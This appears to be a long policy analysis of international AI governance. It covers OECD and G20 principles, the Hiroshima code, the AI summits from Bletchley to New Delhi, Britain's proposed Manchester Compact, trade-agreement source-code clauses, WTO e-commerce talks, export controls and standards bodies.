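Whether an agreement between only the United States and China is enough depends on the kind of rule. Suppose the best developers elsewhere are a year behind. If the two countries froze development, those developers would catch up within a year, and both governments would face the kind of pressure that China's missiles put on the 1987 treaty. If they only required tests that delayed each release by a month, their companies would stay ahead and outsiders would gain little. Alerts about incidents do not help outsiders catch up. Two members are therefore enough for testing and warnings, at least to begin with, but a freeze would need more members before the others caught up.

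The two governments could also influence countries that had not signed their agreement. West Germany was not a party to the 1987 treaty, but in August of that year Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap its 72 Pershing IA missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. American allies that depend on American chips might similarly accept limits on AI. Britain hopes to bring both powers into a wider G20 text in 2027. Countries that depend on neither power would be harder to persuade, as China was in 2007, and they could object that they had no part in writing the rules.

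Chow reports that some former American officials make a more modest case for the talks, which they say give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Washington can gain this insight without an agreement, or even much goodwill. But Beijing can also see what Washington gains, and may disclose less as a result.

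## The OECD, G7, G20 and AI summits

The OECD, the G7, the G20 and a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023 are the main AI forums that are larger than a two-party negotiation but much smaller than the UN. They adopt texts by consensus, and almost everything they have adopted on AI is soft law. Soft law lets them work quickly and address subjects that treaty negotiators avoid, but the texts matter only if legislators or companies act on them.

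### The OECD's principles and definition

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 members, mostly rich democracies. Its 1960 founding convention tasks it with promoting growth, employment and world trade. Members can adopt binding decisions or non-binding recommendations. Both require the agreement of all members, but a member can abstain, which exempts it from the text without blocking the others.

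In May 2019 OECD members adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. It asks organisations that build or run AI to support inclusive growth, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, keep their systems safe and take responsibility for them. It also asks governments to fund research, build digital infrastructure, adapt their regulations, train workers and cooperate. About half of the text concerns developing more AI and using it well, which reflects the OECD's economic mandate.

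OECD members revised the organisation's AI Recommendation in May 2024, after chatbots had become popular. They added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens undue harm, and they gave more attention to false information and the environment. Unlike the Council of Europe's treaty, the Recommendation has no exclusion for national security. Its drafters could leave one out because the text does not bind security services.

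The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more legal effect than its AI principles. The current version, from November 2023, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The word "infers" excludes a spreadsheet that adds up a column by a fixed formula, but not a credit model that has learned from past loans. The 2019 version required "human-defined" objectives and did not mention content. The members changed both points, partly to make sure the definition covered systems that generate text or images.

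The US Congress copied the OECD's 2019 definition of AI into a law on AI research. The later version, with small changes, is in the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Legislators found the definition convenient because it imposes no duties by itself, and companies that sell in several countries prefer a single one. But an omission in the definition would now carry over into all of these laws.

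### China and the G20 principles of 2019

The G20 consists of nineteen large economies, the EU and, since 2023, the African Union. In June 2019, under Japan's presidency, G20 ministers adopted AI principles taken almost word for word from the OECD's. The G20's leaders welcomed them in Osaka later that month. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, which are not OECD members, thereby endorsed the principle that AI developers should respect "human rights and democratic values".

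The OECD's members shifted forums easily by settling the wording of the AI principles among themselves and then offering the finished text to the G20, which includes China. China could accept the principles because they are expressly non-binding and nobody checks how governments apply them. There is little sign that they restrained China's use of AI to watch its own population. Diplomats can still quote the endorsed text to Beijing, but the endorsement is weak evidence that China would accept the same words in a treaty.

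### The Hiroshima code for companies

The G7 is a smaller group made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. In 2023 Japan started talks on generative AI called the Hiroshima AI Process. That October the G7 published a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems.

The code lists eleven actions for developers, including testing their models before and after release, publishing the models' capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights from theft, and labeling AI-generated content where they can. The risks to test for include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The code is more specific about frontier AI than the Council of Europe's treaty but, unlike the treaty, is not binding.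 Because it applies to developers, it does not address police forces or armies that use their products.

The OECD opened a reporting system for the code in February 2025. Each company answers a seven-part questionnaire on matters such as how it identifies risks, secures its systems and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations reported in the first round that April. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a large group of Japanese firms, but not Meta, xAI or any of the main Chinese developers.

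Companies can therefore decline to report, and nobody audits the answers of those that report. A company could write that it tests whether every model could help with biological weapons, without explaining how it tests or what result would stop a release. It might face a legal case in its home country for misleading customers or investors, but the code itself provides no penalty. The code's main value is probably that competitors answer comparable questions in public, which makes a vague answer easier to notice.

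### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits have no founding treaty, fixed membership or secretariat. Each host chooses the guests and the agenda, so the forum's limits can change with the host.

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and confined it mostly to the safety of frontier AI. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group, without China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release. The summit also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio.

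South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. The ministers agreed to work on thresholds, the levels at which risks would be severe without further safeguards. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish their own thresholds by the next summit and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Several of the companies did not publish theirs in time.

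France renamed its summit the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. Delegates from about a hundred countries discussed jobs, energy use, investment and access to AI as well as safety. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It called for AI to be safe and trustworthy but assigned no new work on severe risks.

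The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris against paralysing AI with regulation, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Stronger wording on security might have won over Britain, but it could easily have made the statement less acceptable to the United States.

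By the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, Britain had also changed its emphasis. The British technology ministry's announcement, *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (DSIT, 2026), promoted jobs, public services and projects in Africa, including a computing hub in Cape Town and tools for 40 African languages. More than eighty countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the final declaration, which mentioned secure and trustworthy AI but mostly listed voluntary projects. The companies' new promises concerned statistics on how people use AI and better testing in more languages.

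| Summit | States endorsing the main text | Main agenda | Content on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28, including the US and China | Safety of frontier AI | Recognises possible catastrophic harm; commissions a scientific report |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 leaders; 27 in the ministers' statement, without China | Safety, innovation, inclusion | Work on thresholds; company commitments |
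| Paris, 2025 | About 60, without the US and UK | Jobs, energy, access, investment | General call for safe AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80, including the US and China | Development, skills, access | General call for secure AI |

### Whether the longer guest list weakened the safety content

The table seems to support the simple explanation that each new group of guests brought its own priorities, which left less room on the agenda for safety. Many governments that joined later have no frontier developers and want affordable access to AI more than they want rules for the companies that build it. Their priorities are legitimate, and a summit series that ignored those priorities would have struggled to keep these governments involved.

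Countries as different as Kenya, Saudi Arabia and China signed the Bletchley declaration about catastrophic harm, because Britain had put little else on the agenda. The ministers' statement in Seoul had almost the same number of signatories, yet the Seoul commitments were more specific. The content on severe risks then shrank in Paris, where a new host had chosen a much broader agenda.

In 2023 the G7 wrote a code about dangerous capabilities. At its 2025 summit in Canada, it issued a statement on AI for prosperity, which was largely about helping public services and small businesses adopt the technology. The G7 had the same seven member governments in both years, so new participants can't explain the shift. The Trump administration had taken office in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, and many other governments were by then more worried about falling behind in AI.

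The hosts' agendas and the change of American government probably mattered more than the number of participants. Four summits are too few to separate these causes properly, especially since hosts who want a large attendance also tend to choose a broad agenda. Some of the safety work continued outside the declarations, in Bengio's report and in a network of government testing institutes that the early summits encouraged.

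### The summits on military AI

The Bletchley series has not covered military uses of AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, in The Hague in February 2023. About sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action there. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", which included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

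Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. Its text contained about twenty principles, such as keeping humans responsible for AI-powered weapons, setting clear chains of command, testing systems thoroughly and training the people who use them. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, and the United States and China declined. Delegates blamed strained relations between Washington and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, also described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their rivals do not.

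The New Delhi summit, held the same month, attracted more than twice as many endorsements. Its declaration committed governments to less, on a subject they find less threatening. Endorsing military principles is also harder than voting to discuss them, as 159 states did in the General Assembly in 2024. Although the REAIM principles are not binding, an army that publicly accepts them may have to explain its conduct to allies or parliament, so some governments evidently see even soft law as a constraint.

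### Britain's plan for 2027

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the country as an "honest broker" for a worldwide deal on AI, citing its relations with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He then told the UN General Assembly that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards. A few hours earlier, Trump had told the same audience that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

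The proposal now has a name, the Manchester Compact, and four elements. In the wording of Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), they are as follows:

- AI "does what we want", and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
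- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes the G20 will sign the Compact at its summit in November 2027. He presented it on 30 November 2026 along with a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until the summit to act.

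Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to coordinate financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. The G20 has no legal powers, but its political backing helped change the rules. In London in 2009, its leaders turned an existing group of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board. In 2010, they endorsed tougher capital requirements drafted by a separate committee of bank supervisors, and national authorities then made these binding on banks.

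Brown had one large advantage. Banks were already failing in the countries that mattered most, and the American government wanted a coordinated response.

### How the G20 decides, and what Washington and Beijing want

The G20 has no charter, voting rule or permanent secretariat. The country holding the presidency proposes an agenda, officials known as sherpas negotiate a text, and the leaders adopt it by consensus. Consensus is only a custom, so members can sometimes depart from it. In Johannesburg in November 2025, the leaders who attended adopted a declaration even though the United States had boycotted the summit and objected to their issuing one. Trump then said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit in Miami. Britain could try to adopt the Compact over an American objection in the same way, but the Compact would then leave out the country with the most important AI companies.

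The United States promoted a different approach during its own G20 presidency. Before technology and trade ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, a White House official announced that Washington would ask the G20 not to create new institutions to govern AI. Stan also reports that Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with safety and public trust. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended in person, which is unusual for a meeting of ministers.

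The G20 Innovation Ministerial ended with a consensus statement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The ministers agreed on a six-part framework whose subjects include AI, research, intellectual property, workforce training and supply chains (*G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology*, 2026). They warned against excessively strict rules for new technologies, according to RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*. They also adopted a set of "Carolina Principles". C4IP (2026), an American lobby group for intellectual property, praised the ministers for recognising the downsides of delaying or forgoing innovation as well as the risks of new technology.

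This gives Britain an awkward starting point. Diplomats like to reuse language that a group has already accepted, and any government that finds the Compact too strict can now quote the Chapel Hill statement. The American request also conflicts with the most successful part of Brown's method, since the Financial Stability Board was the kind of body the United States now wants the G20 not to build.

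Trump wrote in a September post, quoted by ABC News, that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes a White House that wants other countries to follow its AI policy while it deals with divisions among its own officials.

The United States does accept some checks on AI companies. On 3 December the White House described a timetable it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to RYT9's *รัฐบาลทรัมป์ถกบิ๊กเทค ขีดเส้นคุมเข้มความปลอดภัย AI* (2026), the companies are to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors to check the safety of their models by the end of the month. This resembles the third element of the Compact. Britain might therefore get further by asking each government to arrange independent checks at home than by proposing an international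 inspector.

China also attended the Chapel Hill meeting. Its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, supported international AI standards but wanted the UN to be the main channel for setting them, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Jiang also called open source an inherent part of AI's development and a way to narrow the digital divide. China could probably accept general language on human control, which it already uses. It would have more difficulty accepting the fourth element if that restricted downloadable models.

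### A smaller group of willing states

If the G20 cannot agree, Britain could go ahead with what Enikos calls a "coalition of the willing". Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. In a later article for the think tank, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Krasodomski is more cautious, writing that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI but needs the United States and China on board.

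The two positions are compatible if the smaller group does a different job. Middle powers could agree on test methods, share the results and publish a common form for reporting incidents without waiting for November 2027. Britain could help them, because its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, by ABC News' figures, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. A short list of signatories also has a precedent, since only ten countries and the EU signed Seoul's main declaration.

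Like the parties to a UN treaty without the United States, such a group could keep a dangerous model out of its own markets but could not stop an American or Chinese company from building one at home. Some of its likely members also want to stay close to the United States, which is promoting a rival declaration. In June 2026 the State Department's Jacob Helberg presented partners with a Declaration on AI Opportunity and told them not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). A government could perhaps endorse both this declaration and the group's agreement, since neither would be binding.

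### What a G20 text could contain

All four elements could appear in a G20 communiqué as principles, because the 2019 text already covers safety, transparency and accountability. They differ in how much other instruments would need to add before a company had to change what it does.

| Element | What a G20 text could contain | What would need another instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | A principle that people can monitor, override and shut down AI | Binding limits on AI that improves itself: national laws or a treaty |
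| Openness about risks | A shared definition of an incident and a common reporting form | A duty to report, with penalties: national laws |
| Independent checks | Endorsement of common test methods | Access to unreleased models: national laws or contracts; foreign inspectors: a treaty |
| Beneficial use | Shared research projects and funding pledges | Keeping models from criminals: criminal law, export controls and security rules |

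Openness about risks is the most promising element for the G20. The G20 could adopt a version of the existing Hiroshima questionnaire, as it did with the OECD principles in 2019. Chinese developers would then be asked to complete it for the first time, though their government would still have to decide whether to require them to answer.

Human control is the easiest element to endorse but the hardest to carry out, partly for technical reasons. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and may not be adequate for much more capable systems. A law can require a developer to keep control of its models, but if nobody knows how to do that, the law could only require the developer to stop until someone finds a method. A G20 communiqué could not enforce that requirement.

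The four elements, as Britain has published them, do not cover police or military use. The G20 could add both because no charter limits its agenda, but it works by consensus, so China, Russia and the United States would all have to agree to the wording. The REAIM summits suggest that few governments might accept a detailed text on military use.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, asked about a British AI bill, indicated that international principles should come first. Britain has also made things harder for itself with this order, because a G20 text gets its force from national laws, and other governments may reasonably ask why they should legislate before the country that proposed the Compact. If Britain waits until after the November 2027 summit to start drafting a bill, its own developers are unlikely to face binding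 duties under the Compact before 2028.

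## Trade agreements and export-control groups

Trade agreements and export controls have legal force, which a G20 text lacks. A government that breaks a trade agreement may face retaliatory tariffs, and a company that ships controlled chips without a licence may face prosecution. But both cover AI as something that people sell or send abroad, so they mostly miss the AI that companies and governments build and use at home.

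Trade agreements also leave out some cross-border sales. The digital chapter of the USMCA, a trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, excludes government procurement. Its rules therefore would not apply if a police force bought foreign software for identifying demonstrators.

### The clause on source code

Software exporters worried that foreign governments would demand their source code in exchange for market access and then pass it to local competitors. Article 19.16 of the USMCA therefore forbids a government to require "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" from another member country as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using that software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code.

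As an exception, regulators and courts may demand code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" (quoted in The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab*; CUSMA is the Canadian name for the agreement). Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) notes that they must protect the code against unauthorised disclosure. More general exceptions allow measures necessary to protect life or health, and measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security.

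Suppose a Canadian authority wants to inspect a model from an American developer. Its legal position depends on what it asks for and when.

| What Canada requires | Likely position under Article 19.16 |
|---|---|
| Tests through the model's ordinary interface | Allowed, because nobody asks for code |
| Training code, after a complaint that the model encouraged self-harm | Allowed as a specific investigation |
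| Code for every advanced model before release | Disputed |
| Access to code for independent auditors or researchers | Forbidden, unless a general exception applies |
| The model's weights | Unclear, because training produces them and no programmer writes them |

The third row matters most for AI safety, since many proposals for frontier AI would have regulators check a model before its release. Canada could argue that examining one named model is a "specific" examination. The United States could reply that a standing demand on every developer is the condition of sale that the clause forbids. If Canada then relied on the exception for life and health, it would have to show that seeing the code was necessary, and the United States could point to tests that don't require the code. Brookings' *Trade in a digital interoperability era* raises but does not answer the question of whether the exceptions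 would cover AI enforcement.

If Canada lost the case, its law would stay in force, but the United States could withdraw trade benefits of similar value. Canadian trade officials would probably raise this risk while the law was being drafted. The clause could therefore weaken a safety rule without anyone bringing a case, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that this had happened.

### Whether the exceptions are enough

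Defenders of these clauses reply, fairly convincingly, that a regulator that suspects a particular product can get its code. The EU's AI Act similarly lets authorities demand a high-risk system's source code only on a reasoned request and after other checks have proved insufficient. Code is also a poor guide to what a large model will do, because much of the model's behaviour comes from training. An inspector who wants to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen will learn more by questioning it than by reading the program that trained it.

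Critics answer that people other than regulators also need access. *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2024) recommends extending the exceptions to workers, consumers and firms, or to people acting for them, outside regulatory and court proceedings. It also proposes a broader exemption for regulation, so that negotiators don't have to keep updating the exceptions as technology changes. This would be modelled on the EU's exemption for data-protection rules in its digital trade agreements. The Institute for Information Law told the House of Lords that Britain should check whether there was enough concrete evidence to justify keeping such clauses, and should seek changes to narrowly drafted ones.

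One such opportunity is the review of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that Britain joined in 2024. Its source-code clause covers only mass-market software and leaves out critical infrastructure, so it forbids less than the USMCA's. But it has no express exception for a regulator's investigation. Negotiators have varied the exceptions a good deal in later agreements, and *Source code provisions and evolving exceptions in economic agreements* (2025) examines how they are changing as governments try to regulate generative AI.

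The exceptions seem sufficient for investigating harm after it has happened. They are much less certain to cover a licensing system that requires every developer to open its code before release. Negotiators signed the USMCA in 2018, before governments were seriously considering such systems. Negotiators could still rewrite it, since the United States has declined to renew it in its current form. The digital rules had not changed by 18 October 2026, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026).

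### The WTO talks on electronic commerce

In December 2017, 71 WTO members began discussing rules for electronic commerce, and the number eventually rose to 91. In 2019, the first Trump administration proposed rules that would guarantee free data flows across borders, stop governments from requiring companies to store data locally, and prohibit reviews of source code.

The Biden administration withdrew these proposals in October 2023. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2023) said that many countries were rethinking their approach to data and source code and needed "enough policy space for those debates to unfold". According to Lawder's *US drops digital trade demands at WTO* (2023), the aim was to give Congress room to regulate large technology companies. The withdrawal is stronger evidence that source-code clauses can restrict later laws than any campaigner's warning, because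 American companies probably had the most to gain from the proposals. The new policy was not very consistent, though, as the United States endorsed strong G7 language in favour of free data flows only days later, according to CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*.

The remaining negotiators then dropped all three subjects and settled for what was easier to agree on (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). The WTO's *Joint Statement Initiative on Electronic Commerce* (2024), the text they published in July 2024, has no article on source code or AI. It covers subjects such as electronic signatures, customs forms, spam and personal data. Each party must have measures against deceptive online selling, which would presumably apply to a foreign company's AI sales assistant, but the text doesn't require anyone to test the assistant before it is used.

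Like the USMCA, the agreement excludes government procurement. It also excludes services that governments supply in exercising their authority. It has no clause on source code, though the parties may return to the subject in later negotiations. For now, the agreement does not stop governments from demanding code from AI developers, which is more useful to a safety regulator than a clause with uncertain exceptions.

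### How the agreement stayed outside the WTO's rules

A finished agreement among some WTO members becomes part of WTO law only if all WTO members agree to add it to Annex 4 of the organisation's founding treaty, which lists agreements that bind only those who join them. *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization* (Jose and Kaukab, 2025) explains that this decision requires consensus and that members cannot vote instead. Any of the 166 members can therefore veto the agreement, even though it would impose no duties on those outside it.

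In February 2025, 71 WTO members asked to add the e-commerce agreement to the WTO's rules. Bangladesh, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Türkiye objected. Brazil, Indonesia and Türkiye had taken part in the talks but disliked some of the agreement's content. Indonesia and Türkiye, for instance, opposed its permanent ban on customs duties for digital products. India worried more that the agreement would damage the WTO's existing e-commerce work programme, which includes all members. Bangladesh was more concerned about priorities such as agriculture. None of the objections that Jose and Kaukab describe concerned AI.

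When the members met again at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, they failed even to renew a temporary ban on e-commerce duties that had lasted since 1998. Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026) reports that Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension, and that 23 countries, including the United States, then promised not to impose the duties on each other.

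Supporters of the larger agreement also went ahead without consensus. On 28 March, 66 members adopted interim arrangements to bring it into force among themselves. They account for about 70% of world trade, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), an announcement by the Australian, Japanese and Singaporean governments. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) lists China and the EU among these members. The United States stayed out, although the first Trump administration had pressed for the talks in 2017 (Kanth, *MC14*, 2026).

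The group had 67 members by July, but the agreement was still outside the WTO's rules. The United States told the other members that the agreement was "not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Pakistan had no problem with the substance, but it objected to the group's plan to have the WTO's director-general and staff run an agreement that the full membership had not accepted. The group's coordinators sent written replies to India's questions in September.

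Ratification will take longer. The version submitted in 2025 needs 45 ratifications, and Switzerland, for example, is consulting the public about joining until 28 January 2027, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *WTO*. Opponents can therefore keep the agreement out of the WTO's treaties but probably cannot stop the group from applying it. Applying it outside those treaties would leave it unclear which WTO services the group may use, including help in settling disputes.

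### AI articles in digital-economy agreements

Some smaller trade agreements do mention AI. In 2020 Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which South Korea later joined. Its article on AI commits governments to "endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for safe and responsible use, and to consider principles such as transparency, fairness and explainability. This commitment is hard to break because governments only have to try. Australia and Singapore also signed a digital-economy agreement in 2020, with a similar article on AI and a firm ban on governments demanding source code.

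The Australian agreement makes protecting the exporter a duty but treats responsible AI as an aspiration. An agreement between Switzerland and Singapore also protects source code, according to Swissinfo. Trade ministries are used to removing obstacles to sales. A company that exports software can tell them exactly which obstacle it wants removed, while people harmed by a model rarely have an equivalent contact there.

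Trade negotiators could do more within their mandate, such as agreeing that their countries will recognise each other's safety tests. A model tested in Singapore would then not have to repeat the same tests in Australia, which would give companies a commercial reason to accept testing. Mutual recognition would not help with models that their developers use only internally.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

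Export-control groups have the opposite purpose from trade forums, since their members agree on which sales to restrict. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan and most of Europe, but not China. The arrangement succeeded a Cold War group through which Western governments had withheld technology from the Soviet bloc.

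The members maintain a list of weapons and a list of dual-use goods, software and technology. Experts propose technical thresholds, and the members adopt changes by consensus, usually at a meeting each December. The lists are not legally binding. Each government writes them into its own law and decides whether to license a particular sale, so two members can follow the same list and reach different decisions about the same buyer.

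The lists have gaps for AI. Their traditional measure of computing power counts calculations on high-precision numbers, but AI chips get most of their speed from calculations on lower-precision ones. The lists also exempt software and technology in the public domain, which would probably include a model whose weights anyone can download. The group's present rules would therefore restrict a secret model more easily than a published one.

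### Matching controls without Russia

Russia kept its seat, and therefore its veto, after invading Ukraine in 2022. Other members were by then restricting technology exports to Russia, so they had little reason to expect it to approve new controls on advanced technology. Russia blocked most significant additions to the lists.

Like-minded governments responded by agreeing on technical descriptions among themselves and adding them to their national lists. Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Spain were among those that adopted controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. In September 2024 the United States published its own version, which exempted many exports from licensing if they went to countries that had adopted matching controls. The exemption gave other governments a reason to copy the wording closely. The EU added similar items to its common list in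 September 2025, although the international groups had not approved them.

In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan both tightened controls on the most advanced chipmaking machines after talks with the United States. The three governments shifted the issue out of the Wassenaar Arrangement without creating a new forum. They have no founding document, voting rule or secretariat, and any of them can change its controls alone. They did not need a large membership because only a few countries make these machines. A rule that all of Wassenaar's members accepted would have looked more legitimate, but it would have come later, if at all.

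### Chip rules and a government's own development

The most important AI export rules are American. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. A year later it revised its measure of performance, which now multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Chips for data centres need a licence if they score 4,800 or more. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for the Chinese market, scores about 2,400.

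Washington can change these rules quickly because no other country has to agree. It stopped sales of the H20 to China for several months in 2025 despite the chip's low score. In January 2026 it began considering sales of the much stronger H200 case by case, and in November it tightened the controls again. This speed is useful to the United States, but other governments cannot rely on a rule that Washington may reverse within a year.

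The United States has also tried to control models directly. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the weights were published. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before most of its requirements took effect.

Even that rule would not have stopped an American company from training a larger model in Texas. A licence requirement applies when an item, or the knowledge of how to make it, goes to another country or a foreign national. The company would need no export licence to build the model, use it to automate its own research, or sell it to an American police force. A government could limit these activities under domestic law, but its partners in an export-control group have no mandate to demand that it do so.

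Export controls can affect how AI is developed in the buyer's country. The United States could license chips for a data centre in the Gulf on condition that its owner guards model weights against theft and reports large training runs. The owner might accept because it has nowhere else to buy equally good chips. These duties would resemble those in many proposed AI treaties, but they would not bind the country selling the chips.

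## Standards bodies and government testing institutes

A chip licence might require a data-centre owner to report large training runs and guard model weights. Somebody still has to define a large run and describe how an auditor would check that the weights are guarded. Engineers settle many such questions in standards bodies, where one country usually cannot block a text. But these bodies have a technical mandate, so they can describe how to test an AI system and cannot decide who may use it.

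### Who writes AI standards

The main international standards committee on AI is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created in 2017. Its voting members are national standards bodies, many of them private organisations. ISO lists the American body as the committee's secretariat. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the committee's work includes basic AI standards, data, trustworthiness and applications.

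Four other organisations write AI standards. IEEE, the engineers' association, lets individuals or companies vote on its standards. CEN and CENELEC write European standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. The ITU is a UN agency, so its members are governments, but companies can join its technical work.

| Body | Who drafts | Who approves | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Experts from national bodies and partner organisations | National standards bodies | Two thirds in favour, at most a quarter against |
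| IEEE | Volunteers | People or companies that join the ballot | 75% in favour, with 75% of ballots returned |
| CEN and CENELEC | Experts from national bodies and partner organisations | National standards bodies | A vote weighted by country size |
| ITU | Governments and companies | Both for technical texts; governments for texts with policy implications | At most one government objecting to a technical text, none to a policy text |

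The joint rules, ISO/IEC (2026), give whoever proposes a standard a head start. The proposer nominates a project leader and should make every effort to supply a first draft, which a working group of experts then revises. Most of these experts formally act in a personal capacity, but a company with products in the field often pays for their time and travel.

Consumer groups, trade unions and bodies such as the OECD can take part as partner organisations. Some can nominate experts and lead a project, but none can vote. In Europe, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 in early 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman has since received a complaint about the committee's transparency and mix of experts.

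Company engineers often know best how an AI system fails, so a standards committee without them would write worse tests. But few other people can afford to attend the meetings. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) favour spreading AI governance over many forums, but want wider access to standards bodies, especially for low- and middle-income countries.

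### Consensus without a veto

ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on a matter of substance from any major group with a stake in the standard. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition meets this description. They must try to resolve it, but they may proceed if they fail. Russia could hold up a text indefinitely in the CCW, but in SC 42 its objection might be recorded in the minutes while the work continued.

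| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on starting the project | Two thirds of participating members voting; experts from at least four or five of them | Usually 12 weeks |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | Consensus in the group | No fixed period |
| Committee | National bodies comment | Consensus, as the chair judges it | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
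| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | Two thirds of participating members in favour; at most a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | Same as for the enquiry | 6 weeks |

If only participating members vote at the enquiry stage, the limit on negative votes is the stricter test. With 40 votes cast, 27 in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the 13 against would exceed the one-quarter limit, so the draft would need 30 in favour.

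The consultation and voting periods alone total at least 38 weeks if every stage takes place and the proposal gets the usual 12 weeks. Drafting and answering comments take much longer. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Committees can save time by skipping the committee stage, or the final vote if the enquiry succeeds and they make no technical changes.

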